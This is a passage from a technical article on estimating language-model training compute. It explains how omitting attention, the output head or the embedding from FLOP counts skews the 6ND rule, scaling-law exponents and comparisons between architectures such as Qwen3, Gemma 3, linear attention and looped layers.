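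Causal attention adds about 4% at 8,192 tokens of context and about 67% at 131,072. The shortcut T/(12d) gives nearly the same answers because grouped-query attention and the gated feed-forward block happen to give this model 11.9d² weights per layer, close to the classic 12d². Counting every pair of tokens, including those the causal mask excludes, would double both percentages.

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens and reports a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule gives the same total after rounding (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵), so the published figure appears to leave out the attention core.

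Erben and colleagues compare the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed total of 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% higher. They say the model trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on sequences of 131,000. If 95% of the tokens get the 4% addition for attention at the shorter length and 5% get the 67% addition at the longer one, attention adds 7.3% on average, which brings the total to 4.06 × 10²⁵. Counting every pair of tokens would bring it to 4.33 × 10²⁵. The mix of sequence lengths therefore explains the whole gap, provided that the detailed calculation left out the pairs that the causal mask excludes.

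The mix is a simplification, because Meta lengthened the context in six stages, from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. The whole process used about 800 billion tokens, which is 5% of 15.6 trillion, but many of those tokens must have been in shorter sequences. If the average context over these stages was half the maximum, the total falls to about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

It is also unclear whether the 800 billion tokens are part of the 15.6 trillion. One passage in Meta's paper describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with an 8K context, followed by the long-context stage. If the 800 billion are additional, the total would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs with the same average context, or 4.26 × 10²⁵ if every added token had the full context. Including the extra tokens therefore changes the total by about as much as including the attention term.

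Erben and colleagues recommend the simple rule for most training phases, and more detailed formulas if training happens mainly on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more. That threshold is too high even for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, where attention adds 10% to the rule's compute estimate at about 20,000 tokens and 51% at 100,000. The threshold should also depend on the model's width, since attention adds 10% at about 5,000 tokens in a model 4,096 wide.

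### Several documents in one sequence

All the attention counts so far assume that one continuous text fills the context. Developers usually place several documents end to end to fill a training sequence, and some add a document mask so that each token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own document. Llama 3 was trained with such a mask.

A document of ℓ tokens has about ℓ²/2 causal pairs. When attention is masked between documents, a sequence of T tokens therefore requires the sum of ℓ²/2 over its documents instead of T²/2. Eight documents of 1,024 tokens fill a context of 8,192 and require one eighth of the nominal attention work. The saving depends on how the lengths are distributed as well as their average, because each length is squared and long documents account for most of the work. If one document has 4,096 tokens and seven others share the remaining space equally, the average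 is still 1,024, but the attention work is 29% of the nominal amount.

Document lengths vary widely between sources. The web pages in Kaplan and colleagues' training set average about 1,130 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list 604 million web documents totalling 1.9 terabytes and 4 million books totalling 2.1 terabytes, which at roughly four bytes per token is about 800 tokens per web document and 130,000 per book. In an 8,192-token sequence, a document mask would remove most of the attention computation for a typical web page, but almost none for a book that fills the whole sequence.

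For Llama 3.1 405B, the document mask makes even the causal count an upper limit. If the whole run used 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is at least the 3.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the weight matrices and at most about 4.06 × 10²⁵. The exact figure depends on document lengths, which Meta did not publish. The mask may not reduce training time in proportion to the operations it saves. Meta notes that it can leave the GPUs with unequal amounts of computation, so those with less to do may have to wait for the others.

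### The smaller omissions

The rule also leaves out the steps that work on one number at a time: the softmax, the activation function, the norms, and the optimizer update. The softmax turns a token's query-key products into weights that add up to one, and Hoffmann and colleagues count three FLOP per head for each query-key pair. The activation function is the nonlinear step inside the feed-forward block.

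The table shows the size of these omissions for Llama 3.1 405B and for a small classic model with heads of length 64, as percentages of the layers' matrix arithmetic. Apart from the softmax figure, the assumed operation counts are deliberately rough and mostly high. The batches are 16 million tokens for the large model and half a million for the small one.

| Omitted step | Assumed cost | 405B model, 8,192-token context | Width 768, 2,048-token context |
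|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3 FLOP per head and pair | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Activation function | 10 FLOP per feed-forward entry | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Norms | 4 FLOP per entry, twice per layer | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Optimizer update | 20 FLOP per parameter per batch | 0.00002% | 0.0007% |

None of these steps would add significantly to a large model's operation count, even if each took several times more operations than assumed. Only the softmax grows with context length, and it always stays small relative to the attention core (0.6% for heads of length 128). All four steps can still take noticeable time because they move a lot of data for very little arithmetic.

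Activation recomputation is a larger but deliberate omission. To save memory, some training runs discard intermediate results and calculate them again in the backward pass. EleutherAI estimates that this adds no more than one forward pass, which would raise the six FLOP per parameter to at most eight. The repeated operations count toward hardware FLOP, the operations the machine executes, but not toward model FLOP. Meta avoided this kind of recomputation for Llama 3 at a context of 8,192 tokens.

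### Errors by context length and width

The errors in a 6ND estimate for a real model can partly cancel. At a context of 8,192, causal attention adds 14% to the matrix arithmetic of Llama 3.1 8B. Applying 6ND to the full 8.03 billion parameters omits that 14% but wrongly includes the embedding, which adds 7%. The result is only 6% below the itemised total. Removing the embedding from N without adding attention would make the estimate worse.

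The table below shows the attention error alone. Each entry is T/(12d), the fraction that causal attention adds to the matrix arithmetic in classic layers when a single document fills the context. Counting every pair of tokens instead of only the causal pairs doubles the entries, while a document mask or a large output head lowers them. An entry of 67% means that 6ND captures 60% of the true total.

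| Width | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 22% | 89% | 356% | 1,422% |
| 2,048 | 8% | 33% | 133% | 533% |
| 4,096 | 4% | 17% | 67% | 267% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 8% | 33% | 133% |
| 16,384 | 1% | 4% | 17% | 67% |

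## How have counting choices changed the results of scaling studies?

A counting error matters little in a single estimate if its size is known, because anyone can correct it. It matters more when researchers fit a trend to many small models and extend it to a much larger one, because the error usually changes with model size and so distorts the trend. The best-documented case is a disagreement about how large a model to train on a given compute budget, which arose partly from leaving the output head out of the count.

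### The compute-optimal exponent

With a fixed number of FLOP, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Somewhere in between is the compute-optimal size, which gives the lowest loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token). Researchers find this size for a range of small budgets and fit a power law:

N* = k × C^a

The optimal number of parameters is N* = kC^a, where C is the budget in FLOP, k is a constant and a is the compute-optimal exponent. Because C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the optimal number of tokens scales as C^(1 − a) and the number of tokens per parameter as C^(1 − 2a). If a is 0.5, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If a is higher, most of any extra budget should go into a larger model.

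Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.88 in their raw data. Their batches of about 524,000 tokens were larger than short runs of small models can use efficiently, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches. This lowered the exponent to 0.73, the figure that later papers usually quote. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the exponent in three ways from more than 400 runs and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

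The table extends these laws to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. For the 0.73 law, the table uses half that budget, because training at the recommended batch size takes twice the compute counted in the adjusted law.

| Exponent | Parameters, for 10 times the FLOP | Tokens, for 10 times the FLOP | Best model for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (Kaplan, raw) | × 7.6 | × 1.3 | 3.7 trillion parameters, 26 billion tokens |
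| 0.73 (Kaplan, adjusted) | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | 485 billion parameters, 198 billion tokens |
| 0.50 (Hoffmann, first method) | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |

DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as many FLOP as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, where the older law recommended 4.68 billion parameters and theirs recommended 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. The vocabulary matrices are a small part of all these models, so including or excluding them hardly changes the results. These tests show that the newer advice was better but don't explain why the older advice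 was wrong.

### What each study counted

Kaplan and colleagues left both vocabulary matrices out of the parameter count N and calculated every compute budget as six times N times the number of tokens.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had a good reason to exclude the embedding from its parameter count, N. Models with different numbers of layers seemed to follow different trends when N included the embedding, but nearly all of them fell on one curve when it didn't. That makes the smaller N a good measure of what a model can learn. But the paper also used it to measure training cost, and it leaves out the output head, which adds to that cost.

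Hoffmann and colleagues included the vocabulary matrix in N. For their first two methods they added up the operations of each part of the network, including attention, and for the third they used 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate rather than to the counts. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, and a typical schedule raises it during a short warmup and then gradually lowers it (decay). Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through a run was taken while the learning rate was still high. A run with a schedule that ended at that point would have reached a lower loss. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still attributes the older result to early, non-converged training. But Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a badly matched schedule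 raises the loss, not that it changes the exponent.

### Correcting the differences one at a time

Tomer Porian and colleagues tested the possible causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They analysed more than 900 training runs of sixteen models (5 million to 901 million parameters) on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. At each of twelve budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they compared the losses of models of different sizes and interpolated to find the best size. They first imitated the older study's setup, then corrected it in steps.

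| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

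Counting the head changes the sizes and budgets that researchers assign to the models, but not the models or their training. This change in counting alone lowers the exponent by 0.129 on RefinedWeb.

The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model, which was too long for the smallest ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only about 100 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warmup did. The smallest models needed extra tokens just to get past the warmup, which made the optimal number of tokens look too high at small compute budgets. As the budget increased, the optimal number of tokens therefore seemed to grow too slowly and the optimal number of parameters too fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting each model's warmup length in tokens equal to its number of parameters.

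Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that matching the learning-rate decay to each run should fix the discrepancy, but doing so lowered the exponent by only 0.031. The experiment in the last row of the table used no decay and still gave an exponent of 0.497, so carefully matched decay is not necessary to obtain the newer law, although it does lower the loss.

The final correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging settings for each model size. With the original batches, small models trained for only a few hundred steps at their best budgets. The tuned batches range from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. The final setup has no learning-rate decay, so the best comparison is with the shorter-warmup row, where the learning rate also hardly fell. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.105 relative to that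 row. When the corrections are made in this order, the head, the warmup and the tuning each account for about a third of the total drop of 0.338.

Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the last step towards a law with an optimal ratio near 20. They checked how much perfect tuning at other ratios might gain and concluded that the effect was probably small. Their final law also predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute budget, which is more than 20,000 times their largest budget.

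### Why the missing head changes the exponent

Porian and colleagues define N as the number of weights in all the matrices, including the head but not the embedding. The table compares this count with the older one for five of their models. The last column shows how much causal attention adds at a context of 2,048 tokens.

| Layers × width | N, millions | Without the head, millions | Error from omitting the head | Addition for attention |
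|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 96 | 5.17 | 0.33 | −93.5% | +11.4% |
| 6 × 224 | 15.6 | 4.30 | −72.4% | +17.6% |
| 10 × 384 | 37.1 | 17.7 | −52.2% | +21.2% |
| 15 × 640 | 108.5 | 76.2 | −29.7% | +18.1% |
| 30 × 1,504 | 901.7 | 825.9 | −8.4% | +10.2% |

Leaving out the head distorts the trend and leaving out attention hardly affects it, even though omitting attention causes a slightly bigger error for the largest model. From the smallest model to the largest, N grows 174-fold. With attention included it grows 173-fold, but without the head it appears to grow about 2,500-fold.

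The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their third method shows why this matters:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other two terms are the losses from having too few parameters and too few tokens. At the best size for a given budget, moving 1% of the budget's product ND from tokens to parameters neither raises nor lowers the loss. This requires αA / N^α = βB / D^β, so D grows as N^(α/β). The budget then grows as N^(1 + α/β), and turning this around gives

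a = β / (α + β)

A researcher might record a wrong count M in place of N and use M in the budget as well. If the error is a constant percentage, so that M = mN, the parameter term becomes A × m^α / M^α. The error changes the fitted constant A but not α, so the exponent a stays the same. The recommended number of tokens per counted parameter changes by a factor of about 1/m when α and β are nearly equal. For example, counting 10% too many parameters lowers the recommended tokens per counted parameter by about 9%.

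A constant added amount, M = N + c, has a different effect. When N grows by 1%, M grows by only N/(N + c) of 1%. This fraction is the local slope of M against N on logarithmic axes. The actual loss falls exactly as before, so the fitted exponent α′ has to make up for the difference:

α′ × N / (N + c) = α, so α′ = α × (N + c) / N

Leaving out 25 million parameters makes c negative. For a 50-million-parameter model, α′ is then half of α, while for a 5-billion-parameter model it is 99.5% of α. No single exponent fits both, so the fitted α′ falls between them and is too low, which makes a = β/(α′ + β) too high. If α and β are equal, the true value of a is 0.5, but its local value near 50 million parameters would appear to be 0.67.

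In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the sizes of Chinchilla's scaling models in two ways and fitted the law again. Multiplying every size by the same factor left α nearly unchanged. Adding a constant of between about −40 million and +40 million parameters to every size moved α from 0.199 to 0.481. If β is 0.366, the corresponding values of a are 0.65 and 0.43. Although the models go up to 16 billion parameters, an error of at most about 40 million has this large an effect because of the smallest models.

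The output head's share of compute shrinks as models grow, while attention adds an almost constant percentage. When Porian and colleagues repeated their analysis with attention included, they found similar exponents. The recommended model size at Chinchilla's compute budget still rose by about 16 billion parameters, because small differences grow over such a long extrapolation.

### How much of the gap was due to counting?

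Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from Chinchilla's fitted law, assumed it was correct, and calculated what a researcher would have found by leaving out the embedding and studying only small models. In the sizes of Chinchilla's scaling models they found the approximate relation

total = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

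where M is the number of non-embedding parameters. The cube root arises because the vocabulary matrix grows in proportion to the width, while the layers grow with its cube if the model keeps the same shape. The two parts are equal when M is about 10 million.

They then generated artificial training curves for twenty models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Fitting a power law to these curves gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used for Chinchilla's law. The relation is not a true power law, so the fitted exponent is a compromise between local exponents that vary with model size. With the constants that gave 0.78, their formula has a local exponent of about 0.76 for the very smallest models, almost 1 at 2 million non-embedding parameters and 0.53 at 1.5 billion.

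Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, each with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 with non-embedding parameters. Changing the learning-rate schedule had less effect. Those exponents ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, and the highest came from using one untuned learning rate for all the models.

Both papers therefore reject learning-rate decay as the main cause and find that the counting choice matters more than any other single factor, but they disagree about how much it explains. Pearce and Song find that the counting choice, combined with the use of small models, accounts for nearly all of the adjusted exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues try to explain the raw exponent of 0.88, and attribute only about a third of the drop from that value to the counting choice. They also note that Pearce and Song do not identify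 the warmup problem.

Porian and colleagues also explain the 0.73 differently. They kept their tuned batch sizes and learning rates but restored the long warmup and again left the head out of the count, and got 0.717. On this account, the batch-size adjustment had already corrected the tuning problem, and the other two errors produced the 0.73.

The papers' estimates of each error's effect are inconsistent. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, the counting error alone raises the exponent by 0.25, but in Porian and colleagues' larger experiments, the counting error and the long warmup together raise it by only 0.22. Different models and data could explain some of this, but the effect of each error probably also depends on which others are present. Porian and colleagues corrected the count while the other errors remained, whereas Pearce and Song introduced the counting error into an otherwise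 sound setup. A run with tuned optimizers, a short warmup and only the head omitted from the count would help to separate the effects, but Porian and colleagues' main results do not include one.

Counting choices also affected estimates of how quickly loss falls as compute budgets grow. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a loss proportional to C^(−0.057), while Chinchilla's law implies that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.155) or C^(−0.178), depending on the constants used. Pearce and Song get exponents of −0.066 to −0.069 from Chinchilla's law when they leave out the embedding, use small models and drop the constant E. Porian and colleagues noticed that two errors had offset each other. Long warmups and oversized batches made the losses of small models too high, and omitting the head made their budgets too low, so the curve of best loss against compute looked almost the same before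 and after the corrections. A smooth, plausible loss curve is therefore weak evidence that compute was counted correctly.

### Which measure of size to use

Pearce and Song recommend that scaling studies report total parameters. That total is a good basis for estimating training cost only if the embedding and the head share one matrix. The smallest model in Porian and colleagues' set has separate matrices, so its total would be 10.0 million parameters, of which only 5.2 million take part in matrix multiplications. Using the total would overcount those weights by about as much as omitting the head undercounts them.

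Studies are also hard to classify consistently by what they count. Pearce and Song say the study behind MiniCPM, a family of small language models, follows Kaplan and colleagues in using non-embedding parameters or compute. Porian and colleagues say it counts the head, as their own study does.

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024), the report on an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the parameter count and measures a model by its non-embedding FLOP per token. For classic layers, with L layers, width d and context length T, this is

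M = 72Ld² + 12LdT

and the budget is C = M × D, with no factor of six. The two terms are the familiar ones for the layers' weight matrices and for all-pairs attention. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek compared this measure with parameter counts that included and excluded the head, and found that it gave the best prediction of the loss at large scales.

M includes twice the attention computation that a causal model needs and leaves out the output head. For the largest of the sixteen models in the table above, these two errors nearly cancel, leaving M only 2% above the itemised count. M is 26% too low for the model with a width of 384 and 74% too low for the smallest model. A study that relied on M would therefore need to keep its smallest models fairly large or add the output head to the count.

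DeepSeek found an exponent close to Chinchilla's on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and suggested that better data favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for their budgets. If either explanation is right, the data can shift the exponent by about half as much as omitting the head did.

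### Three readings of Chinchilla's own sizes

Parameter counts in the newer Chinchilla study are also inconsistent. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the reported sizes of fifty Chinchilla scaling models with the sizes implied by their listed dimensions. The standard formula, which counts four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices per layer, gave a different size from the reported one for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A formula with five attention matrices matched the reported sizes of 44 models and reduced the largest gap to 8.7%.

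They then fitted the scaling law three times, using the reported sizes, the four-matrix sizes and the five-matrix sizes. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. For every tenfold increase in compute, it fell by 0.6 tokens per parameter with the four-matrix sizes, 1.0 with the five-matrix sizes and 1.2 with the reported sizes. The uncertainty is too large to say that these rates differ.

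The algebra above shows why this widespread discrepancy had so little effect. A classic layer has 12d² weights, and a fifth attention matrix raises that to 13d². Leaving out the extra matrix therefore lowers the layers' weight count by 1/13, or 7.7%, at every model size. This almost constant percentage error changes the fitted constant but not the exponent.

The Chinchilla and Gopher models also seem to have the fifth matrix. Both have 80 layers, with widths of 8,192 and 16,384 respectively. Multiplying twelve by the number of layers and the width squared gives 64.4 billion and 257.7 billion parameters, well below the stated 70 billion and 280 billion. Replacing twelve with thirteen gives 69.8 billion and 279.2 billion, and the vocabulary matrix makes up most of the small remainder.

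Relative position encodings are a likely explanation. These represent the distance between two tokens rather than each token's position in the text. In the version introduced with Transformer-XL in 2019, each layer has an additional matrix, the same size as an ordinary key matrix, that turns encodings of distance into keys. Pearce and Song describe Chinchilla's position embeddings as non-learnable, which is compatible with this design because fixed encodings can pass through a learned matrix. But the match in size is only indirect evidence, since Hoffmann and colleagues do not say that they counted such a matrix, and their FLOP formula lists only the usual four attention matrices.

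A fifth attention matrix that appears in the parameter count but not in the FLOP formula would also explain an odd result in their check of the 6ND rule. For a 6.8-billion-parameter model, their itemised count came to 0.99 times 6ND, although it included the attention core, which 6ND leaves out and which should have pushed the ratio above 1. The listed dimensions give 6.3 billion parameters with four attention matrices and 6.8 billion with five. Dividing the layers' FLOP by 6ND gives 0.99 if N is the larger figure and about 1.08 if it is the smaller. The rule therefore looks accurate for this model partly because the extra matrix in N makes up for the missing attention core.

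### Uncertainty from the fit itself

Even with the same counts, the fitting method can change the recommended number of training tokens. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the recommendation is 1.5 trillion tokens under Hoffmann and colleagues' first method and 4.1 trillion under their third, which has an exponent of 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) partially reconstructed the data and refitted the third method. The new constants imply an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues say the correction came from fixing problems in the fitting procedure and leaving the results unrounded.

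Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a more general problem: curves that fit the same scaling runs equally well can give very different predictions for larger runs. For each of four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, they searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from standard fitting software stopping short of the best fit, but they also showed on artificial data that predictions can differ by a factor of about 75 even among fits within 1% of the best possible one.

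The power law may also be too simple. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their higher compute budgets than a power law predicts, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large runs. Correct counting would not remove any such error, because the vocabulary matrices are a negligible share of the parameters in models that large.

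## Can counts compare model families with different designs?

A scaling study usually varies the size of one design, so a reader who knows its counting convention can often correct the results. Comparisons between designs are harder to correct because the same convention can overcount one model and undercount another. The error depends on the vocabulary, the kind of attention and the number of times each layer runs.

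### Two small models with large vocabularies

Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and Google's Gemma 3 1B are small open models from 2025. Each uses one matrix for both its embedding and its output head, but their attention differs. All 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B use full causal attention, and its queries have a combined length q of 2,048, twice the model's width. Gemma 3 1B has a q of 1,024, and 22 of its 26 layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to at most the latest 512 tokens.

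The table applies the earlier formulas to the dimensions in the two configuration files. FLOP counts are in billions per training token, and the count for the attention core includes only the query-key pairs that the masks allow.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × width | 28 × 1,024 | 26 × 1,152 |
| Vocabulary | 151,936 | 262,144 |
| All parameters | 596 million | 1,000 million |
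| Parameters without the vocabulary matrix | 440 million | 698 million |
| FLOP, layers' weight matrices only | 2.64 | 4.19 |
| FLOP, with the output head | 3.58 | 6.00 |
| FLOP, with head and attention core, 2,048 tokens | 4.28 | 6.17 |
| FLOP, with head and attention core, 8,192 tokens | 6.39 | 6.33 |
| FLOP, with head and attention core, 32,768 tokens | 14.85 | 6.94 |

Gemma has more parameters than Qwen with or without the vocabulary matrix, which holds 26% of Qwen's parameters and 30% of Gemma's. Gemma also needs more FLOP per token up to a context of about 8,000 tokens, but Qwen needs more beyond that. Under the 6ND rule, Gemma would need 68% more FLOP than Qwen at every context length, but at 32,768 tokens Qwen needs more than twice as many as Gemma.

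The ranking by size can also change if the vocabulary shares differ more. Google's Gemma 3 270M has 268 million parameters, 63% in the vocabulary matrix. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-135M has 135 million, 21% in the vocabulary matrix. Gemma is twice as large by total parameters but 6% smaller without the vocabulary matrix. These two would count as nearly equal in a study that matched models by non-embedding parameters, although Gemma's weight matrices, including the output head, take twice as much arithmetic per token as SmolLM2's.

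### Designs that break the link between parameters and operations

Training an ordinary layer with W weights takes 6W + 6qT FLOP per token, where T is the context length. Many newer designs change one or both terms.

| Design | Training FLOP per token and layer |
|---|---|
| Full causal attention | 6W + 6qT |
| Sliding window of w tokens | 6W + 12qw × (1 − w/2T) |
| Sparse attention to p selected tokens | 6W + 12qp + 6iT |
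| Latent attention | 6W + 3(q + v)T |
| Linear attention in chunks of B tokens | 6W + 12d²/h + 12dB |
| State-space layer (Mamba) | 6W + 6mz or 6W + 21mz |
| Layer that runs r times | r × (6W + 6qT) |
| Layer that runs once per c tokens | 6W/c + 6qT/c² |
| Lookup table | 0 |

Sliding windows save a lot of attention computation only if the window is much shorter than the context. Gemma's 512-token window removes 97% of the causal pairs in its local layers at 32,768 tokens. A window half as long as the context removes only a quarter of them, because all the predecessors of tokens in the first half of the sequence fit inside the window.

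**Sparse attention** lets each token attend to a fixed number of earlier tokens, which a small extra network (the indexer) selects. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its operation count grows with the context. In the formula, i is the combined length of the indexer's queries. The documentation of NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, a set of operation-count formulas in one of the company's training libraries, describes a count that includes both the attention and the indexer.

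In a layer with 128 heads, queries of length 192 and values of length 128, selecting 2,048 tokens from a context of 131,072 cuts the attention core's FLOPs by a factor of 32. Including the indexer that makes the selection, with 64 heads of length 128, lowers the total reduction to a factor of 2.3. That figure comes from NVIDIA's formula, which counts all token pairs for the indexer but only causal pairs for full attention. Counting only causal pairs for both would give a factor of 4.3.

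**Latent attention** compresses the keys and values into a short vector, which saves memory when the model generates text. In training, the layer expands that vector into full-length keys and values, so the attention core doesn't shrink. The combined length of the values, v, can differ from q. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, but its q is 24,576 and its v is 16,384. Using the width in place of both would give about a third of the attention core's true size.

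**Linear attention** keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them, so its compute per token doesn't depend on context length. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained three such designs and a LLaMA-style transformer at nominal sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly with a context of 8,192 tokens. They found that the linear models did better on text prediction and commonsense questions for the same FLOP, but worse on retrieval.

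Their FLOP formulas include every token pair for LLaMA and leave out the output head, although the vocabulary has 100,280 entries. The next table shows how many times more FLOP LLaMA needs than HGRN2, one of the linear designs, under these formulas and two alternatives.

| Count | 70M models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no output head (as published) | 3.4 | 1.32 |
| Causal pairs, no output head | 2.2 | 1.15 |
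| Causal pairs, with output head | 1.3 | 1.15 |

LLaMA has the higher FLOP count in every row, but the gap nearly disappears for the smallest models because the head adds the same large number of FLOPs to both designs and the causal mask halves LLaMA's attention core. Halving the pairs inside HGRN2's chunks as well would lower its count by at most 2%. Shen and colleagues trained LLaMA with FlashAttention-2, which skips most of the masked pairs, so the published count overstates the computation the chips performed. A causal count would move LLaMA's loss curve towards lower FLOP and reduce the linear models' lead.

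**State-space layers** such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size summary. The formula uses their inner width m and the summary size z for each inner entry. NVIDIA's earlier *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas* (2025) uses 6mz for updating the summary and omits part of the work because the chunk size isn't in the configuration. The other NVIDIA library uses 21mz. With a width of 4,096, an inner width of 8,192 and a z of 128, using 21mz instead of 6mz raises this step from about 1% to about 4% of the layer's matrix arithmetic, which is too little to affect most comparisons.

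**Lookup tables** add parameters but almost no operations, the opposite of repeated layers. Some designs add tables beyond the ordinary embedding, indexed by a token or a short run of tokens. A table with a million rows at a width of 4,096 holds 4.1 billion parameters. Under the 6ND rule, it would count as 25 billion FLOP per token, more than half of what the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B need.

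### Layers that run more than once

Repeating a layer with the same weights adds computation without adding parameters, so a contest to build the smallest model encourages it. In *Auto-Research Arena*, automated research systems that had to minimise parameters discovered looped transformers, which repeat layers in this way. One entry cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million. The benchmark limited repetition by capping training at 239 million FLOP per token, the amount the original program used. The cap still allowed the 13.2-million-parameter model up to 18 FLOP per parameter per token, three times what the rule assumes.

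Utpala, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models*, compared looped and ordinary training on a fixed FLOP budget. Their models generate text by repeatedly correcting a noisy sequence instead of predicting the next token. There is no causal mask, so counting every token pair is correct here. The network has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 170 million parameters. In the looped version, two early layers run between 1 and 12 times, with the number drawn at random for each training step. If ρ is the cost of those two layers as a fraction of the whole unlooped network, then

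cost of a looped step / cost of an ordinary step = 1 + (average number of runs − 1) × ρ

The average is 6.5 runs when all numbers from 1 to 12 are equally likely. The value of ρ depends on how the count treats the vocabulary matrices. Utpala and colleagues plot their results under two conventions. Their Chinchilla convention counts both the embedding and the head as full matrix products, and their Kaplan convention counts neither. The table adds the 6ND rule and a count that includes only the head, which is closest to the arithmetic the chip performs.

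| Count | ρ | Cost of a looped step | FLOP saved at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 0 | 1.00 | 3.9 to 5.0 times |
| Embedding and head (Chinchilla) | 0.096 | 1.53 | 2.7 to 3.3 times |
| Head only | 0.121 | 1.67 | about 2.5 to 3.0 times |
| Neither (Kaplan) | 0.167 | 1.92 | about 2.1 to 2.7 times |

The Chinchilla row gives the published savings, which cover two datasets and two ways of sampling the number of runs. The other rows come from converting the computation per step. The main conclusion, that looping saves computation, holds under every count, but the size of the saving depends on the count used. The 6ND rule overstates the saving most because it leaves out the computation in the repeated layers.

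The Kaplan variant rescales the two curves by different amounts, although Utpala and colleagues write that it "only rescales the axis". Leaving out the vocabulary lowers the FLOP count of an ordinary step by 43% and that of a looped step by 28%. A looped design that reduced computation by a factor of less than 1.26 under the Chinchilla count would have appeared to waste computation under the Kaplan count. The two counts would differ less for a larger model.

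### A module that runs once per four tokens

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, describe a model with the opposite property. It starts from the 32-layer design of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version and inserts 8 layers in the middle that predict "concepts", each a summary of four consecutive tokens. Those 8 layers hold as many parameters as ordinary ones but run once per four tokens. The model therefore stores 40 layers and computes the equivalent of

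32 + 8/4 = 34 layers per token

This slightly overstates the compute, because the attention core in the added layers shrinks by a factor of 16 rather than 4. If N counts only non-embedding parameters, the 6ND rule would overestimate the layers' training compute by about 18%. Cao and colleagues therefore don't use the rule in their scaling experiments. Like DeepSeek, they add up the FLOP per token from the architecture and multiply by the number of training tokens.

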